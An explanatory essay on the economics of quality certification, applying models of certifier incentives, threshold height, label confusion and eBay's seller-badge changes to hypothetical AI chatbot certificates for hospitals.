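A simple case shows how a certifier can earn a lot while telling buyers almost nothing. Chatbots are worth anything from nothing to $100,000 to a hospital, spread evenly, and cost nothing to supply. The certifier charges $50,000 for a certificate that shows only that the seller bought it. Hospitals assume that a chatbot without one is worthless, so practically all sellers buy it. Hospitals then treat a certified chatbot as average and pay $50,000 for it, all of which goes to the certifier. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) reconstructs this outcome and calls it purely rent-extracting, because the certifier collects money and the market as a whole gains nothing. On the measures above, the share explained is about zero, because only a missing certificate is informative and that almost never happens.

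The result depends on several assumptions, and later economists have relaxed them one at a time.

If a certifier must charge every applicant the same fee, it makes the most profit by giving good and bad sellers the same certificate, because a seller who knows that its product is poor won't pay the full fee to have that made public. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that if the fee may vary with the certificate awarded, the certifier can make the same maximum profit while disclosing everything. Regulators have proposed flat fees for credit rating agencies so that an agency would gain nothing from a generous rating, but this result implies that flat fees would also give the agency a reason to disclose less.

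Stahl and Strausz point out that the market must also work efficiently without certificates, so that certification only redistributes money. In Akerlof's market for lemons, information creates new sales, and a certifier can profit from providing it.

*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers choose the quality of their products, rather than having it fixed in advance, a certifier improves both buyers' information and the quality sellers provide. Quality remains below what full information would produce.

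Finally, sellers must know their quality. In Celik and Strausz's model they know it only in part, so the certifier can reveal what the seller already believes or run tests that teach everyone something new. It does the first completely, by offering certificates at different prices so that each seller's choice reveals its beliefs. It limits the second because a more accurate test offered to weak sellers would tempt strong ones, who are more likely to do well on it, to pose as weak. The certifier would then have to leave the strong sellers more money to stop them. In the paper's main worked example it runs no informative test, even though testing is free. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related result for sellers who start with no knowledge of their own, where the certifier chooses a noisy test even though it could use an accurate one. Limiting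 tests would be more damaging for AI, because the developer may not know how its system behaves in rare emergencies.

#### Which of these assumptions a government scheme escapes

A government that charges nothing for certificates, as Dubai does, differs from Lizzeri's certifier mainly in having no fee income to protect, so it doesn't need to give good and bad firms the same certificate. It also hopes to change how firms behave, so their quality isn't fixed.

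But a government scheme often has no rivals, and in Lizzeri's model competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A certifier that doesn't seek profit may also have aims other than informing buyers. Dubai bases its tiers on a company's contribution to the local economy, and a ministry that wants to promote its AI industry may be happy for most applicants to pass.

Many government schemes also bring back the profit motive by having applicants hire private assessors. Asseyer and Weksler model a scheme in which a regulator designs the test and a profit-seeking certifier sets the fee. In their model, sellers don't initially know their own quality, and buyers can't see who took the test. A very precise test lets the certifier charge so much that only some sellers take it, and those with poor results can pass as untested. A less precise test can sometimes leave buyers better informed,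 because the fee is lower and more sellers take the test.

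## How the height of the threshold changes what a certificate says

Suppose the check never makes a mistake and every firm that qualifies applies. A higher threshold then raises the average quality of both holders and non-holders. If the threshold for hospital chatbots goes from 50 to 60, the chatbots that score between 50 and 60 lose their certificates. They were the weakest holders and become the strongest non-holders, so both averages go up. The certificate becomes more informative only if the holders' average rises faster, which widens the gap between the groups.

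### When quality is spread evenly

Let the safety scores run from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and call the threshold t. Holders score between t and 1, so they average (1 + t)/2. Non-holders score between 0 and t and average t/2. The quality gap is

(1 + t)/2 − t/2 = 1/2

whatever the threshold. With t at 0.9, holders average 0.95 and non-holders 0.45. With t at 0.1, the averages are 0.55 and 0.05. Easing the threshold from 70 to 40 in the earlier example widened the gap from 30 points to 36, but only because the check made errors.

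The share explained does depend on the threshold. A certificate reduces the buyer's average squared error by the square of the gap, multiplied by the share of chatbots that have the certificate and by the share that don't. Here that is 1/4 × (1 − t) × t. Without a certificate the error is 1/12, so the share explained is

t(1 − t)/4 ÷ 1/12 = 3t(1 − t)

This share is 75% when t is 0.5 and only 27% when t is 0.1 or 0.9. When t is 0.9, a hospital knows that the ten certified chatbots in every 100 score between 0.9 and 1, but knows only that the other 90 score between 0 and 0.9. When t is 0.1, it can identify the ten worst but learns little about the 90 that passed. The most informative single threshold therefore certifies half the market. A certificate with two grades, one for scores above 1/3 and a higher one for scores above 2/3, explains 89%.

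### A few excellent systems, or a few dangerous ones

Quality is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose testers try to trick hospital chatbots into giving dangerous advice and record how many hours each one lasts before it fails. The average is 20 hours, but most fail much sooner and a few last for days. An *exponential* distribution is a standard way to describe this pattern. The share of chatbots that last longer than x hours is then e^(−x/20), where e is about 2.718, so 37% last more than 20 hours and 14% last more than 40.

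If the threshold is 20 hours, holders last 40 hours on average and non-holders 8, a gap of 32 hours. If the scheme owner raises the threshold to 40 hours, holders average 60 and non-holders 14, a gap of 46 hours. The non-holders' average rises by only 6 hours because most of them are weak chatbots that were never close to qualifying. If the threshold t and the gap are both measured in multiples of the market average, the gap is t/(1 − e^(−t)), which keeps growing as t rises.

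Now suppose the testers count how many emergencies each chatbot misses in 1,000 conversations. The average is again 20, but this time most chatbots miss only a few and a handful miss many. A chatbot qualifies if it misses no more than a set number. With a limit of 20, certificate holders miss 8 on average and non-holders miss 40. If the scheme owner eases the limit to 40, holders miss 14 and non-holders miss 60. The gap widens from 32 to 46 because the chatbots that still fail are the ones that miss the most emergencies.

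The table shows the share explained in each market.

| Chatbots that qualify | Even spread | A few excellent | A few dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 10% | 59% |
| 80% | 48% | 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 48% | 48% |
| 20% | 48% | 65% | 20% |
| 10% | 27% | 59% | 10% |

Certifying the top fifth is close to the best choice in a market where only a few chatbots are excellent, but a poor choice where only a few are dangerous. AI safety could fit either case, depending on the property. Few chatbots may resist determined attacks, while nearly all might recognise an obvious emergency.

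The best height for the threshold depends as much on the buyer's purpose as on the market. A hospital that wants one excellent chatbot for emergency calls benefits most from a certificate that few products can get. A hospital that is buying 40 administrative tools may only want to avoid the worst tenth of the market. A certificate for the top tenth would not help it tell the 80 acceptable products in every 100 from the ten bad ones. Xiang Hui, an economist who has studied certification on eBay, made a similar point about ride-hailing in a research highlight from the American Economic Association. Passengers just need a ride, so a platform might lower the bar to exclude the worst drivers and bring in more middling ones.

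### Honour and stigma

Economists have studied the same two averages in people's reputations for doing good. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) models people who decide whether to do something costly for others, such as voting or not polluting. Those who care most do it and the rest don't. The *honour* of taking part depends on how much participants care on average, and the *stigma* of abstaining on how much abstainers care. The reputational reward for taking part is the difference between these averages, multiplied by how much people value their image. If certified firms replace participants and uncertified firms replace abstainers, that difference is the quality gap.

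The results agree with the invented markets above. The difference grows as the cut-off rises if people become steadily rarer as you move up the scale, as the long-lasting chatbots do, and shrinks if they become more common. Bénabou and Tirole credit this to Jewitt's *Notes on the ‘Shape’ of Distributions* (2004). They think that most people are in the middle, with few at either end, and in that case the difference is usually smallest at a middling cut-off. They call behaviour "respectable" when everyone but the worst people does it, such as not committing serious crimes, and "admirable" when only the best do it, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. When many people do something and many don't, neither choice reveals much about a person.

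A certificate can also be respectable or admirable. Energy Star is a respectable label for American dishwashers because nearly all of them have it, so one without it looks bad. A seal that only three developers in the world had earned would be admirable, and no one would think less of a developer for lacking it.

A stricter threshold can widen the quality gap between certified and uncertified firms while reducing the share of quality variation that the certificate explains. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the gap is measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. If half the market qualifies, the gap is 1.6 and the certificate explains 64% of the variation. If only a tenth qualifies, the gap widens to nearly 2, but the certificate explains only 34%. Buyers learn more about the whole market when the share explained is higher, but what one firm gains from having the certificate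 depends on the gap. A scheme that certifies about half the firms therefore informs buyers best but gives each firm the weakest reputational reason to apply. This is a problem for a voluntary scheme because firms that see little reward can stay out.

Government benefits could make up for the weak reputational reward. Bénabou and Tirole find that, for a single-peaked spread, subsidies should be highest where taking part and abstaining are both common, and lowest where almost everyone or almost no one takes part. By analogy, access to public contracts would help most when a certificate's threshold is middling. They also subtract the reputational reward from the ideal subsidy, because one person's better image comes at the expense of everyone else's. The same applies to certificates when quality is fixed, since the average chatbot is no better than before and any gain for holders in buyers'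 estimates is a loss for non-holders.

A legal minimum changes the gap too. In the market with an even spread and a threshold of 0.5, holders average 0.75 and non-holders 0.25. If a law removes every chatbot below 0.2, the remaining non-holders average 0.35 and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Patients are safer, but a firm gains less from the voluntary certificate because the chatbots without one are now safer on average.

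The evidence for this model comes from other fields. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in Britain, which about 97% of people paid before the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then jumped to about 15%. The old kind of tax returned in 1993, but evasion was still above its original level in 2009. This would fit the idea that evasion became less shameful as it became more common. A certificate that almost every firm holds might be similarly fragile if several well-known firms gave it up at once.

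### The threshold that draws the most effort

So far each firm's quality has been fixed, so moving the threshold only changed which firms qualified. In practice, a developer can do more testing if a certificate makes it worthwhile. In Albano and Lizzeri's model, a seller chooses its quality, and better quality costs more, though less for an efficient seller than for an inefficient one. Without a certifier, buyers can't verify quality and so won't pay for it, and the seller provides none. The certifier can't sell a certificate that gives buyers almost no information, as Lizzeri's monopolist did when quality was fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that sellers have no reason to provide quality unless information reaches buyers.

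If the certifier reveals only whether a seller has passed a threshold, the efficient sellers apply and the inefficient ones sell nothing. An example with five invented chatbot firms illustrates the effect on effort. Hospitals again pay $1,000 per safety point, and the certificate is free. Each firm's costs rise with the square of its score, so each has a break-even score, the highest it can reach without losing money. These scores are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If hospitals could see exact scores, each firm would profit most at half its break-even score, so the firms would choose 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10.

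With a pass/fail certificate, a firm that qualifies has no reason to exceed the threshold, because hospitals can't see the extra points. A firm that cannot afford to reach the threshold has no reason to try at all. The table treats firms that would exactly break even as taking part.

| What hospitals see | Firms taking part | Total safety points | Value to hospitals minus firms' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
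| Pass at 20 | 5 | 100 | $54,000 |
| Pass at 40 | 4 | 160 | $57,000 |
| Pass at 60 | 3 | 180 | $39,000 |
| Pass at 80 | 2 | 160 | $16,000 |
| Pass at 100 | 1 | 100 | $0 |
| Exact scores | 5 | 150 | $75,000 |

A threshold of 60 draws the most total effort. Raising it from 40 to 60 adds 20 points of effort at each of three firms and loses the 40 points of the firm that drops out, a net gain of 20. Raising it to 80 adds 20 points at each of two firms but loses the third firm's 60, a net loss of 20. The scheme owner should raise the threshold only as long as the firms that stay add more effort than is lost from the firms that leave.

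Firms far from the threshold respond very differently from firms near it. At a threshold of 20, the most capable firm does just enough to pass, scoring less than half of the 50 points it would have offered if hospitals could see exact scores. At 60, the two least capable firms give up, although they would have offered 20 and 10 with exact scores. The middle firm doubles its score from 30 to 60 and earns nothing for it, while the firm with a break-even score of 80 goes from 40 to 60. Real sellers also seem to aim for the threshold. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) suggests that a clearer threshold on eBay motivated sellers just to reach it.

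Among the five thresholds in the table, 60 draws the most effort from firms, but 40 leaves the most value after costs. At 60 the five firms produce more safety than they would if hospitals saw exact scores, though at a much higher cost. A government might still prefer 60 if a safer chatbot also protects people other than its buyers, such as patients whom a hospital's ambulance reaches sooner because the chatbot sent fewer false alarms.

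In *Optimal Quality Certification*, Zapechelnyuk (2020) finds that simple systems such as pass/fail rules are optimal, under standard assumptions, when a certificate has to encourage producers as well as inform consumers. This result concerns the form of the certificate, and the right height of the threshold still depends on what firms can afford. A scheme owner would need to know what safety work costs firms near the threshold, which is hard to find out in a market as young as AI.

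A profit-seeking certifier draws out less quality than the free certificate in this example can. Albano and Lizzeri find that it can maximize its profit by charging a higher fee for a better result. Each extra point of quality then raises the fee the seller pays as well as the price it receives, so the seller chooses lower quality than it would if buyers could see everything for free. Sellers below a certain level of efficiency drop out. In an earlier working paper, *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (1997), Albano and Lizzeri write that the amount of information a certifier discloses strongly affects the spread of quality that sellers produce.

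### When buyers don't know how strict the certificate is

In all of these examples, the hospital knows the threshold. But it doesn't know the threshold for Dubai's seal or Korea's CAT, and buyers don't know it for many environmental labels. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) studies what happens when buyers must infer from the same label both how good the product is and how hard the label was to get.

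In Harbaugh and colleagues' simplest example, quality and the label's threshold are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and every firm that qualifies gets the label. Buyers who know the threshold expect, on average, a quality of 3/4 from a product that meets it and 1/4 from one that doesn't. Buyers who don't know it expect 2/3 and 1/3. More products can meet an easy threshold than a hard one, so seeing a label suggests that its threshold is easy. Buyers expect a threshold of 1/2 before seeing a label and 1/3 after seeing one. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke that he didn't want to join a club that would have him as a member. On average, a label with a known threshold explains half of the variation in quality, and a label with an unknown one explains a third.

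Uncertainty about the threshold does the most harm to a good firm that buyers expect to be bad, because that firm has the most to gain from a trustworthy seal and loses most of that gain. Suppose a hospital thinks that a seal is equally likely to require a score of 20 or a score of 80. It has never heard of one applicant, and guesses that the firm has a 50% chance of scoring at least 20 and a 5% chance of scoring at least 80. When this firm displays the seal, the hospital concludes that the threshold is probably 20, and raises its estimate of the chance that the firm scores at least 80 from 5% to just 18%. If the hospital had known that the threshold was 80, the seal would have raised that estimate to 100%. For a famous developer, which the hospital gives a 95% chance of scoring at least 20 and a 60% chance of scoring at least 80, the seal with the uncertain threshold raises the second estimate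 from 60% to 77%.

A qualified firm may decide not to apply for a certificate if buyers don't know the threshold. Suppose the quality of chatbots is spread evenly from worthless to perfect, a perfect one is worth $100,000 to a hospital, and hospitals think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If hospitals expect every qualified firm to have the certificate, getting it is worth about $33,000 to a firm. If no firm has it, getting it is worth only about $17,000, because a firm without it looks average rather than below average. When applying costs $20,000, the market can end up with every qualified firm applying or with none. If hospitals knew the threshold, those two values would rise to $50,000 and $25,000 on average, and it would usually be worth paying $20,000 to apply even if no other firm did.

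More labels make the problem worse. If buyers cannot tell which labels are stricter, they can conclude from a label only that the firm has met the easiest standard, even if it has met the hardest. By Harbaugh and colleagues' formula, a labelled product has an expected quality of 0.67 with one label on the market and 0.58 with four, and expected quality approaches the market average of 0.5 as the number of labels grows. A foreign hospital that sees TTA's three marks for the first time could be in a similar position.

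One remedy is for buyers to expect one particular label. A firm without that label then looks as if it couldn't qualify, even if it has another. Harbaugh and colleagues call such a label "focal" and mention the Nordic Swan and Germany's Blue Angel, which more firms use than the European Union's Flower label for almost all kinds of product. They suggest that a "look for the label" campaign can help even when consumers don't know the exact threshold. A government is well placed to run such a campaign, and it can also make its own seal focal without advertising by requiring it in public contracts.

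Buyers may also assume that a label is harder to get if reputable firms hold it and easier to get if disreputable firms do. Disreputable firms therefore want the labels that reputable firms have, and reputable firms want to avoid sharing a label with them. This gives a scheme owner a reason to sign up well-known firms early. IBM was among the first holders of Dubai's top tier, which may have made the seal look more demanding to buyers who knew little about the criteria.

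Harbaugh and colleagues think their model fits consumer goods best, because businesses that buy materials or parts have strong reasons to find out what a label means. A hospital's purchasing department might read the criteria, while a patient choosing a health app probably wouldn't. The model treats quality as fixed. Harbaugh and colleagues expect confusion to do more harm if firms choose their quality, since a firm would save money by meeting only the easiest standard.

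### What publishing the criteria and pass rates would change

Publishing the criteria would tell buyers the threshold, which on average helps them and helps firms that meet a demanding standard, but it would hurt holders of an easy certificate. If the threshold is 0.1, buyers expect a holder's quality to be 0.67 when they don't know the threshold and 0.55 when they do. In this example, publication makes holders look worse whenever the threshold is below 1/3. A scheme owner that wants to please its holders may therefore prefer vague criteria, and a buyer who understands this should suspect that vague criteria are easy to meet.

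Buyers need to know what level a firm must reach, so publishing a list of topics, as DCAI has done, is not enough. Even precise criteria for AI may be too technical for most buyers to interpret. A hospital might read that a chatbot must resist 95% of attacks from a standard set and not know whether that's difficult.

Buyers who don't know how high the threshold is could estimate it from the share of firms that have the certificate. Harbaugh and colleagues show that if there is one label and every firm that qualifies gets it, this estimate becomes more precise as the number of firms grows. If 30 of 100 chatbots have the label and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold must be about 70. The share has to be of all the firms on the market, because a scheme that passes 95% of its applicants may be so strict that only the best firms apply.

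Mistakes in the check and missing applicants would mislead a buyer who used this method. If the check in the earlier example grants 41 certificates when only 30 chatbots deserve one, a buyer would put the threshold at 59 instead of 70. If the check is perfect but only half of the 30 apply, the buyer would put it at 85. A pass rate can also rise because firms have improved or because the criteria have become easier, so the scheme owner would need to publish a separate pass rate for each version of the criteria.

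Energy Star avoids some of these problems for commercial buildings because it ranks each one against similar buildings. Anyone who has read the rule knows that only about a quarter of them can qualify, even without understanding how energy use is measured. An AI scheme could do the same only if it had test results for most of the systems on the market, including those of developers that never applied. It would be simpler for one certifier to issue ranked labels such as bronze, silver and gold, as Harbaugh and colleagues suggest for standards that are hard to explain. Buyers would then know which label is harder to get, even if they didn't know how hard any of them is.

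## What happened when real certification thresholds moved

The closest evidence on the effects of changing a certification threshold comes from online sellers and refrigerators, not AI. Most of it is from eBay, which has changed the rules for its seller badge more than once and has a record of every sale. eBay is a company, not a government, but its badge works like a certificate. The main difference is that eBay checks sellers every month without waiting for them to apply. A seller without the badge has therefore fallen short of the criteria, whereas an AI developer without a certificate may not have applied.

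### eBay's stricter badge in 2009

Until 2009 eBay gave a "Powerseller" badge to sellers who sold at least 100 items, or $1,000 worth, every month for three months. They also needed 98% positive feedback and an average of 4.6 out of 5 in buyers' detailed ratings. In September 2009 eBay replaced it with a "Top Rated Seller" badge. Sellers had to meet the old conditions and have made at least 100 sales worth $3,000 over the past year, with almost no one- or two-star ratings and almost no disputes with buyers. A senior director at eBay explained that the old scheme had rewarded volume more than good service, while buyers took the badge as eBay's endorsement.

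When eBay tightened the criteria for its seller badge, the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%, then began to recover as sellers adjusted. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, studied the change across about 400 product categories, from lamps to digital cameras, which were all subject to the same rule. They calculated that, of the sellers who had the badge just before the change, fewer than 10% would fail the new criteria in some categories and as many as 50% in others. They then checked whether the categories that lost more badges changed more afterwards. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all categories alike, such as a busy Christmas. When they repeated the comparison around dates on which eBay had not changed the badge, they found no effect.

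Their model has three kinds of seller. Suppose that equal numbers of sellers offer quality of 20, 50 and 80, and that buyers pay for the average quality they expect. With the threshold at 50, badge holders average 65 and the rest average 20. If eBay raises the threshold to 80, holders average 80 and the rest average 35. The price for the best sellers rises from 65 to 80. The price for the worst rises from 20 to 35, because buyers can no longer tell them from middling sellers. The price for middling sellers drops from 65 to 35 unless they work harder and reach 80. A stricter badge should therefore attract new sellers at the top and bottom of the quality range and discourage those in the middle.

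#### Who entered the market

More new sellers entered the categories that lost more badges, but the 2018 paper gives two sizes for the effect. For each extra 10% of badge holders that a category lost, Hui and colleagues report 3% more entry in the introduction and 1.2% in the results. Both figures may describe the same finding, because the results count entrants for each existing seller. *Online Appendix for “Raising the Bar”* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2021), the appendix to the published article, gives about 34 entrants for every 100 existing sellers in the month before the change, so an extra 1.2 entrants is an increase of about 3.5%.

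The increase was temporary. It was half as large when the comparison covered six months instead of three, and in months seven to twelve it was too small to distinguish from zero. It came mainly from the most affected fifth of categories, where the number of entrants rose by about 25%. The least affected fifth showed no obvious change.

About 87% of these entrants already sold something else on eBay, and a seller who had earned a badge in one category could use it in another. Categories that lost more badges drew more entrants who already had one. Much of the improvement among entrants therefore came from good sellers moving in from other categories.

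eBay's published feedback is too generous to measure improvement well, since the average seller scores 99.3%. The researchers instead counted positive ratings as a share of all sales, including unrated ones, because earlier research had shown that buyers who leave no rating have often had a bad experience. For each extra 10% of badge holders that a category lost, the score of its new sellers rose by about 0.6 percentage points in the first three months and was still about 0.4 points higher in months seven to twelve. The improvement in quality lasted longer than the increase in entry. The measure covers only entrants who were still selling in their second year.

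The evidence for a wider spread of quality is uneven. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) divided entrants into ten groups by quality and found that the top two groups were clearly better after the change. The bottom groups tended to be worse, as the model predicts, but those results could be due to chance. The analysis used only the 228 categories with enough entrants. Across all categories, the pattern was similar but no longer statistically significant. Xiang Hui told the American Economic Association that a stricter badge brings in more sellers of both very high and very low quality, but the data support the claim about high-quality sellers better than the one about low-quality sellers.

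#### What existing sellers did

The average existing seller did not measurably improve. In the first six months, the sellers who improved were those who lost the badge and regained it within three months. Others who lost it showed no change over that period. In months seven to twelve, sellers in the hardest-hit categories who had kept the badge throughout also did better, and so did those who had lost it and not quickly regained it, so some of the response may have been slow. Because few sellers changed their behaviour at first, Hui and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the change in new sellers' quality was probably due to which sellers entered, not to extra effort.

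On eBay, a higher certification threshold mainly changed the behavior of sellers who were close enough to reach it. This is less encouraging for a government that wants a stricter certificate to make existing developers more careful.

#### What happened to prices

The study's estimates of the effect on prices changed a good deal between versions. The table shows the change in each group's prices relative to the average price of the same product.

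| Sellers | 2018 version, one month before and after | 2019 version, one month before and after | 2019 version, three months before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the badge | −0.5% | +2.2% | +5.4% |
| Lost the badge | −6.7% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Never had it | −1.5% | +0.5% | +2.7% |

In both versions, sellers who lost the badge did worse than the other two groups. But in the 2018 version no group gained in price, and sellers who kept the badge did not do measurably better than those who never had it. In the 2019 version, prices rose for the best sellers and for those without a badge, as the model predicts. The later version compares only new goods sold at a fixed price, which are easier to match, and unlike the first it doesn't compare each seller with its own earlier prices. Because the estimated effect shrank from nearly 7% to under 1% when the method changed, it is a poor basis for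 predicting how much an AI developer would lose if it lost its certificate.

The 2019 version also estimates what buyers gained. In an eBay auction the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so the gap between the winner's own bid and the price is a fair guide to the winner's benefit. By this rough method buyers gained about 2% on average, though this varied widely by category. According to the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the gains came largely in markets with more complaints. This suggests that a stricter badge would help most in categories where buyers often have trouble and might add little where they rarely do.

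The study's emphasis also changed. The first result in the abstract of the 2018 paper was that entry increased. The 2019 draft reported the number of entrants as a descriptive statistic, because its model allows that number to rise or fall. The abstract of the published article, *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023), mentions only the distribution of quality and the behaviour of existing sellers. The finding that a stricter certificate attracts more sellers overall is therefore the one to rely on least.

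#### How much of this was the threshold

The 2009 badge differed from the old one in more than its threshold. eBay began using dispute records that buyers could not see, so the badge gave buyers new information. Holders also got a 20% discount on eBay's fees and a higher place in search results. At the same time, eBay changed its search ranking and simplified its selling procedures. The comparison between categories accounts for changes that affected all of them equally, and the results were similar after adjusting for the better search position. Still, the study measures the combined effect of a stricter badge, better data and bigger rewards, so a government that only raised a threshold might see a smaller effect.

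After the standard was tightened, buyers could infer more from a badge and less from its absence. Before the change, a buyer who saw no badge could assume the seller fell short of a fairly easy standard. Afterwards, about 96% of sellers had no badge, including many that had held one a month earlier. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found that the badge on eBay's British site raised demand most where few other sellers had it.

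The eBay test of the spread of quality needed at least 100 entrants in each category, and a country may not have 100 companies selling hospital chatbots. If three middling developers stayed out of the market after a certificate became stricter, nobody could tell whether the certificate or their finances had been the cause.

eBay's entrants could also carry their good records with them, because a seller who ships lamps on time will probably ship cameras on time. A company with a Dubai AI Seal can likewise move from recruitment software into hospital chatbots and keep the seal, but its record with job applicants would be a weak guide to how its chatbot handles a heart attack.

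The 2% gain counts only the people who won the auctions. A late parcel mostly hurts its buyer, but a chatbot that misses an emergency hurts a patient who did not choose or pay for it. A full account of a stricter AI certificate would have to include those patients, which could make the case for strictness stronger than it was on eBay. That account would also be much harder to produce. The researchers could judge eBay's new sellers because buyers had rated so many of the sales, whereas a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never learn of the mistake, and hospitals have no such ratings to consult.

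### An easier tier below the top one

A badge that requires a long sales record excludes good new sellers. One remedy is to add an easier tier for them. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studied a field experiment on a large online marketplace that had a single certification tier. The marketplace added a lower tier that depended less on a seller's history.

The new tier increased demand for good young sellers because buyers could now distinguish them from the rest of the large uncertified group. These sellers improved their quality and became more likely to earn the top tier later. But some established sellers, who found good service harder to provide, reduced their effort and settled for the new tier instead of the top one. Overall effort rose or fell depending on how much weight a market's criteria gave to past performance.

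The five invented chatbot firms from the discussion of thresholds show how the second effect can outweigh the first. Hospitals pay $1,000 per safety point, and the firms' break-even scores are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. With a single threshold of 80, the strongest firm makes $16,000 per customer, the second breaks even and the others get no certificate. If the scheme owner adds a lower tier at 40, the strongest firm would make $24,000 per customer there and the second $20,000, so both switch to it. The third and fourth firms get certified there too.

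The total is still 160 safety points, but it now comes from four chatbots at 40 instead of two at 80. Hospitals have more choice of chatbots for questions about parking and visiting hours, but a hospital that needs an 80 for emergency calls can no longer find one. To keep the strongest firm in the top tier, the government would have to offer it benefits worth at least $8,000 per customer, such as preference in public contracts, and the second firm would need at least $20,000. In the experiment only some established sellers moved down, so the top tier in a real market might not empty like this. Still, the example shows why a scheme owner should check what its best certificate holders would earn in a lower tier before adding one.

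The marketplace added a new tier without changing the top tier's criteria. Even so, the top mark may have come to indicate something different about its holders, because the sellers who found it hardest to keep had left. Having no mark also became a worse sign, since a good newcomer could now get one. Adding a tier can therefore change what a strict certificate indicates, even if its criteria stay the same.

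The part of this finding about history may be the most useful for AI. An assessor can ask for a year of records from a shop that sells the same kind of thing all year, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. KT needed a new certificate when it released a new model, and a rule that required 12 months of safe use would have left that model uncertified for its first year. A provisional tier, based on tests and open to new products, would let hospitals distinguish a well-tested newcomer from an untested one. The experiment suggests that such a tier can attract good newcomers, but also that an established developer may find it good enough and stay there.

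### Measuring what sellers do instead of what buyers report

In February 2016 eBay changed the criteria for its badge. Under the old rules, a sale counted as defective if the seller cancelled it or if the buyer left negative or neutral feedback, gave one or two stars for the item's description or the shipping time, or filed a claim. No more than 2% of a seller's sales could be defective. Under the new rules, a sale counted as defective only if the seller cancelled it or left a claim unresolved and eBay decided against the seller. eBay also stopped using buyers' ratings to judge shipping and used parcel-tracking records instead, with a limit of 5% late shipments.

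At the same time, eBay cut the limit on defects from 2% to 0.5%. Far fewer sales now counted as defective, and eBay chose the new limit to keep the number of badge holders about the same. An outsider who compared only the two percentages would have wrongly concluded that the standard had become four times as strict. Outsiders could easily misread an AI certificate in the same way if the scheme owner changed the test conversations and the pass mark together.

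In the 2022 version of their study, Hui and colleagues followed 380,978 sellers in 336 categories. They explain the case for the new rules with an imaginary seller who does everything perfectly but still gets some complaints. If 1% of buyers complain and the limit is 2%, a seller with 20 orders passes only if nobody complains, which has a probability of 82%, while a seller with 2,000 orders is almost certain to pass. In a category with fussier buyers, where 3% complain whatever the seller does, the large seller can expect 60 complaints and is allowed 40, so its chance of passing is below 1%. The small seller still has a 54% chance of getting no complaints and passing.

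Under the old rules, a perfect seller could fail because of its buyers or its size. Sellers in categories with fussy buyers had to exceed the official standard to be sure of passing, and some probably gave up. When eBay dropped most of the buyers' reports, the badge became easier to get in those categories relative to others, and the share of certified sellers became more similar across the site. Buyers could then interpret the badge in much the same way in any category. A single national AI certificate that relied on user complaints would have the same problem as the old badge. Users of a legal chatbot might complain far more than users of a recipe chatbot, even if both were equally well made.

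#### Sellers aimed at the limit

After the announcement, sellers improved on the measures the new badge used, and those whose records fell just short of the new threshold improved much more than those who had just cleared it. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) describes sellers who learned where the cutoff was and adjusted their effort to stay just above it. The old rules were so noisy that a careful seller would leave a margin for bad luck, but the new ones let sellers work out exactly how much effort was enough. A clearer rule can therefore bring sellers below the threshold up to it and also lower the performance of some above it.

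Buyers' reports did not change in the same way. Hui and colleagues plotted monthly figures for items that were not as described, items that never arrived and the share of positive feedback, and saw no systematic change in any of them. It is reassuring that these measures did not get worse after they were dropped from the badge's criteria, but sellers' better performance on cancellations and shipping did not make buyers visibly happier either. "Means-ends decoupling", Cihon and colleagues' term for when a scheme enforces its criteria properly without achieving its purpose, would look much like this, although monthly averages could hide a small benefit.

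Buyers still valued eBay's badge after its criteria changed. Hui and colleagues matched more than six million sales of identical products in the same week and found that certified sellers got prices 1.5% higher than other sellers before the change and 1.8% higher after it. In the published version (2025), they found that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in markets where eBay's own records agreed more closely with buyers' reports. eBay had explained the new criteria to sellers, but nobody seems to have explained them to buyers, and fewer than 1% of buyers ever opened the profile page that showed the detailed ratings. Sifat and Alam conclude that buyers worked out what the badge meant from how well it matched their own experience.

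Someone who buys 30 things a year on eBay soon notices whether the badge goes with good service, but a hospital might buy one chatbot in five years and see few serious failures from it. If an AI certificate's criteria drifted away from what matters to patients, the price premium for certified products might not fall, because buyers would have too little experience to notice.

Many AI certificates, like eBay's newer badge, assess inputs, meaning what a firm does. Gyeonggi province, for example, got its certificate for its committees and lines of responsibility. But an AI developer usually writes its own logs, whereas an eBay seller can't easily invent a good record because a delivery company's scans show when a parcel left. eBay also went on displaying buyers' feedback separately, so a buyer could check the badge against the results. A government scheme that certifies procedures could similarly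 publish each holder's reported incidents next to its entry in the register.

The redesign may also have helped large sellers, who improved more than small ones. Sales seem to have become more concentrated among them, especially where buyers were fussiest. In an interview with Sifat and Alam, the researchers suggested certifying individual listings instead of whole sellers, so that a small seller could earn trust for one product without a long sales history. For AI, this supports certifying individual chatbots, so that a small company with one excellent chatbot could compete with a large one whose size helps it earn a company-wide badge. The researchers also advised platforms to assume that sellers will aim for whatever the badge measures, to watch for decline in what it leaves out, and to revise the criteria when that happens.

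### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

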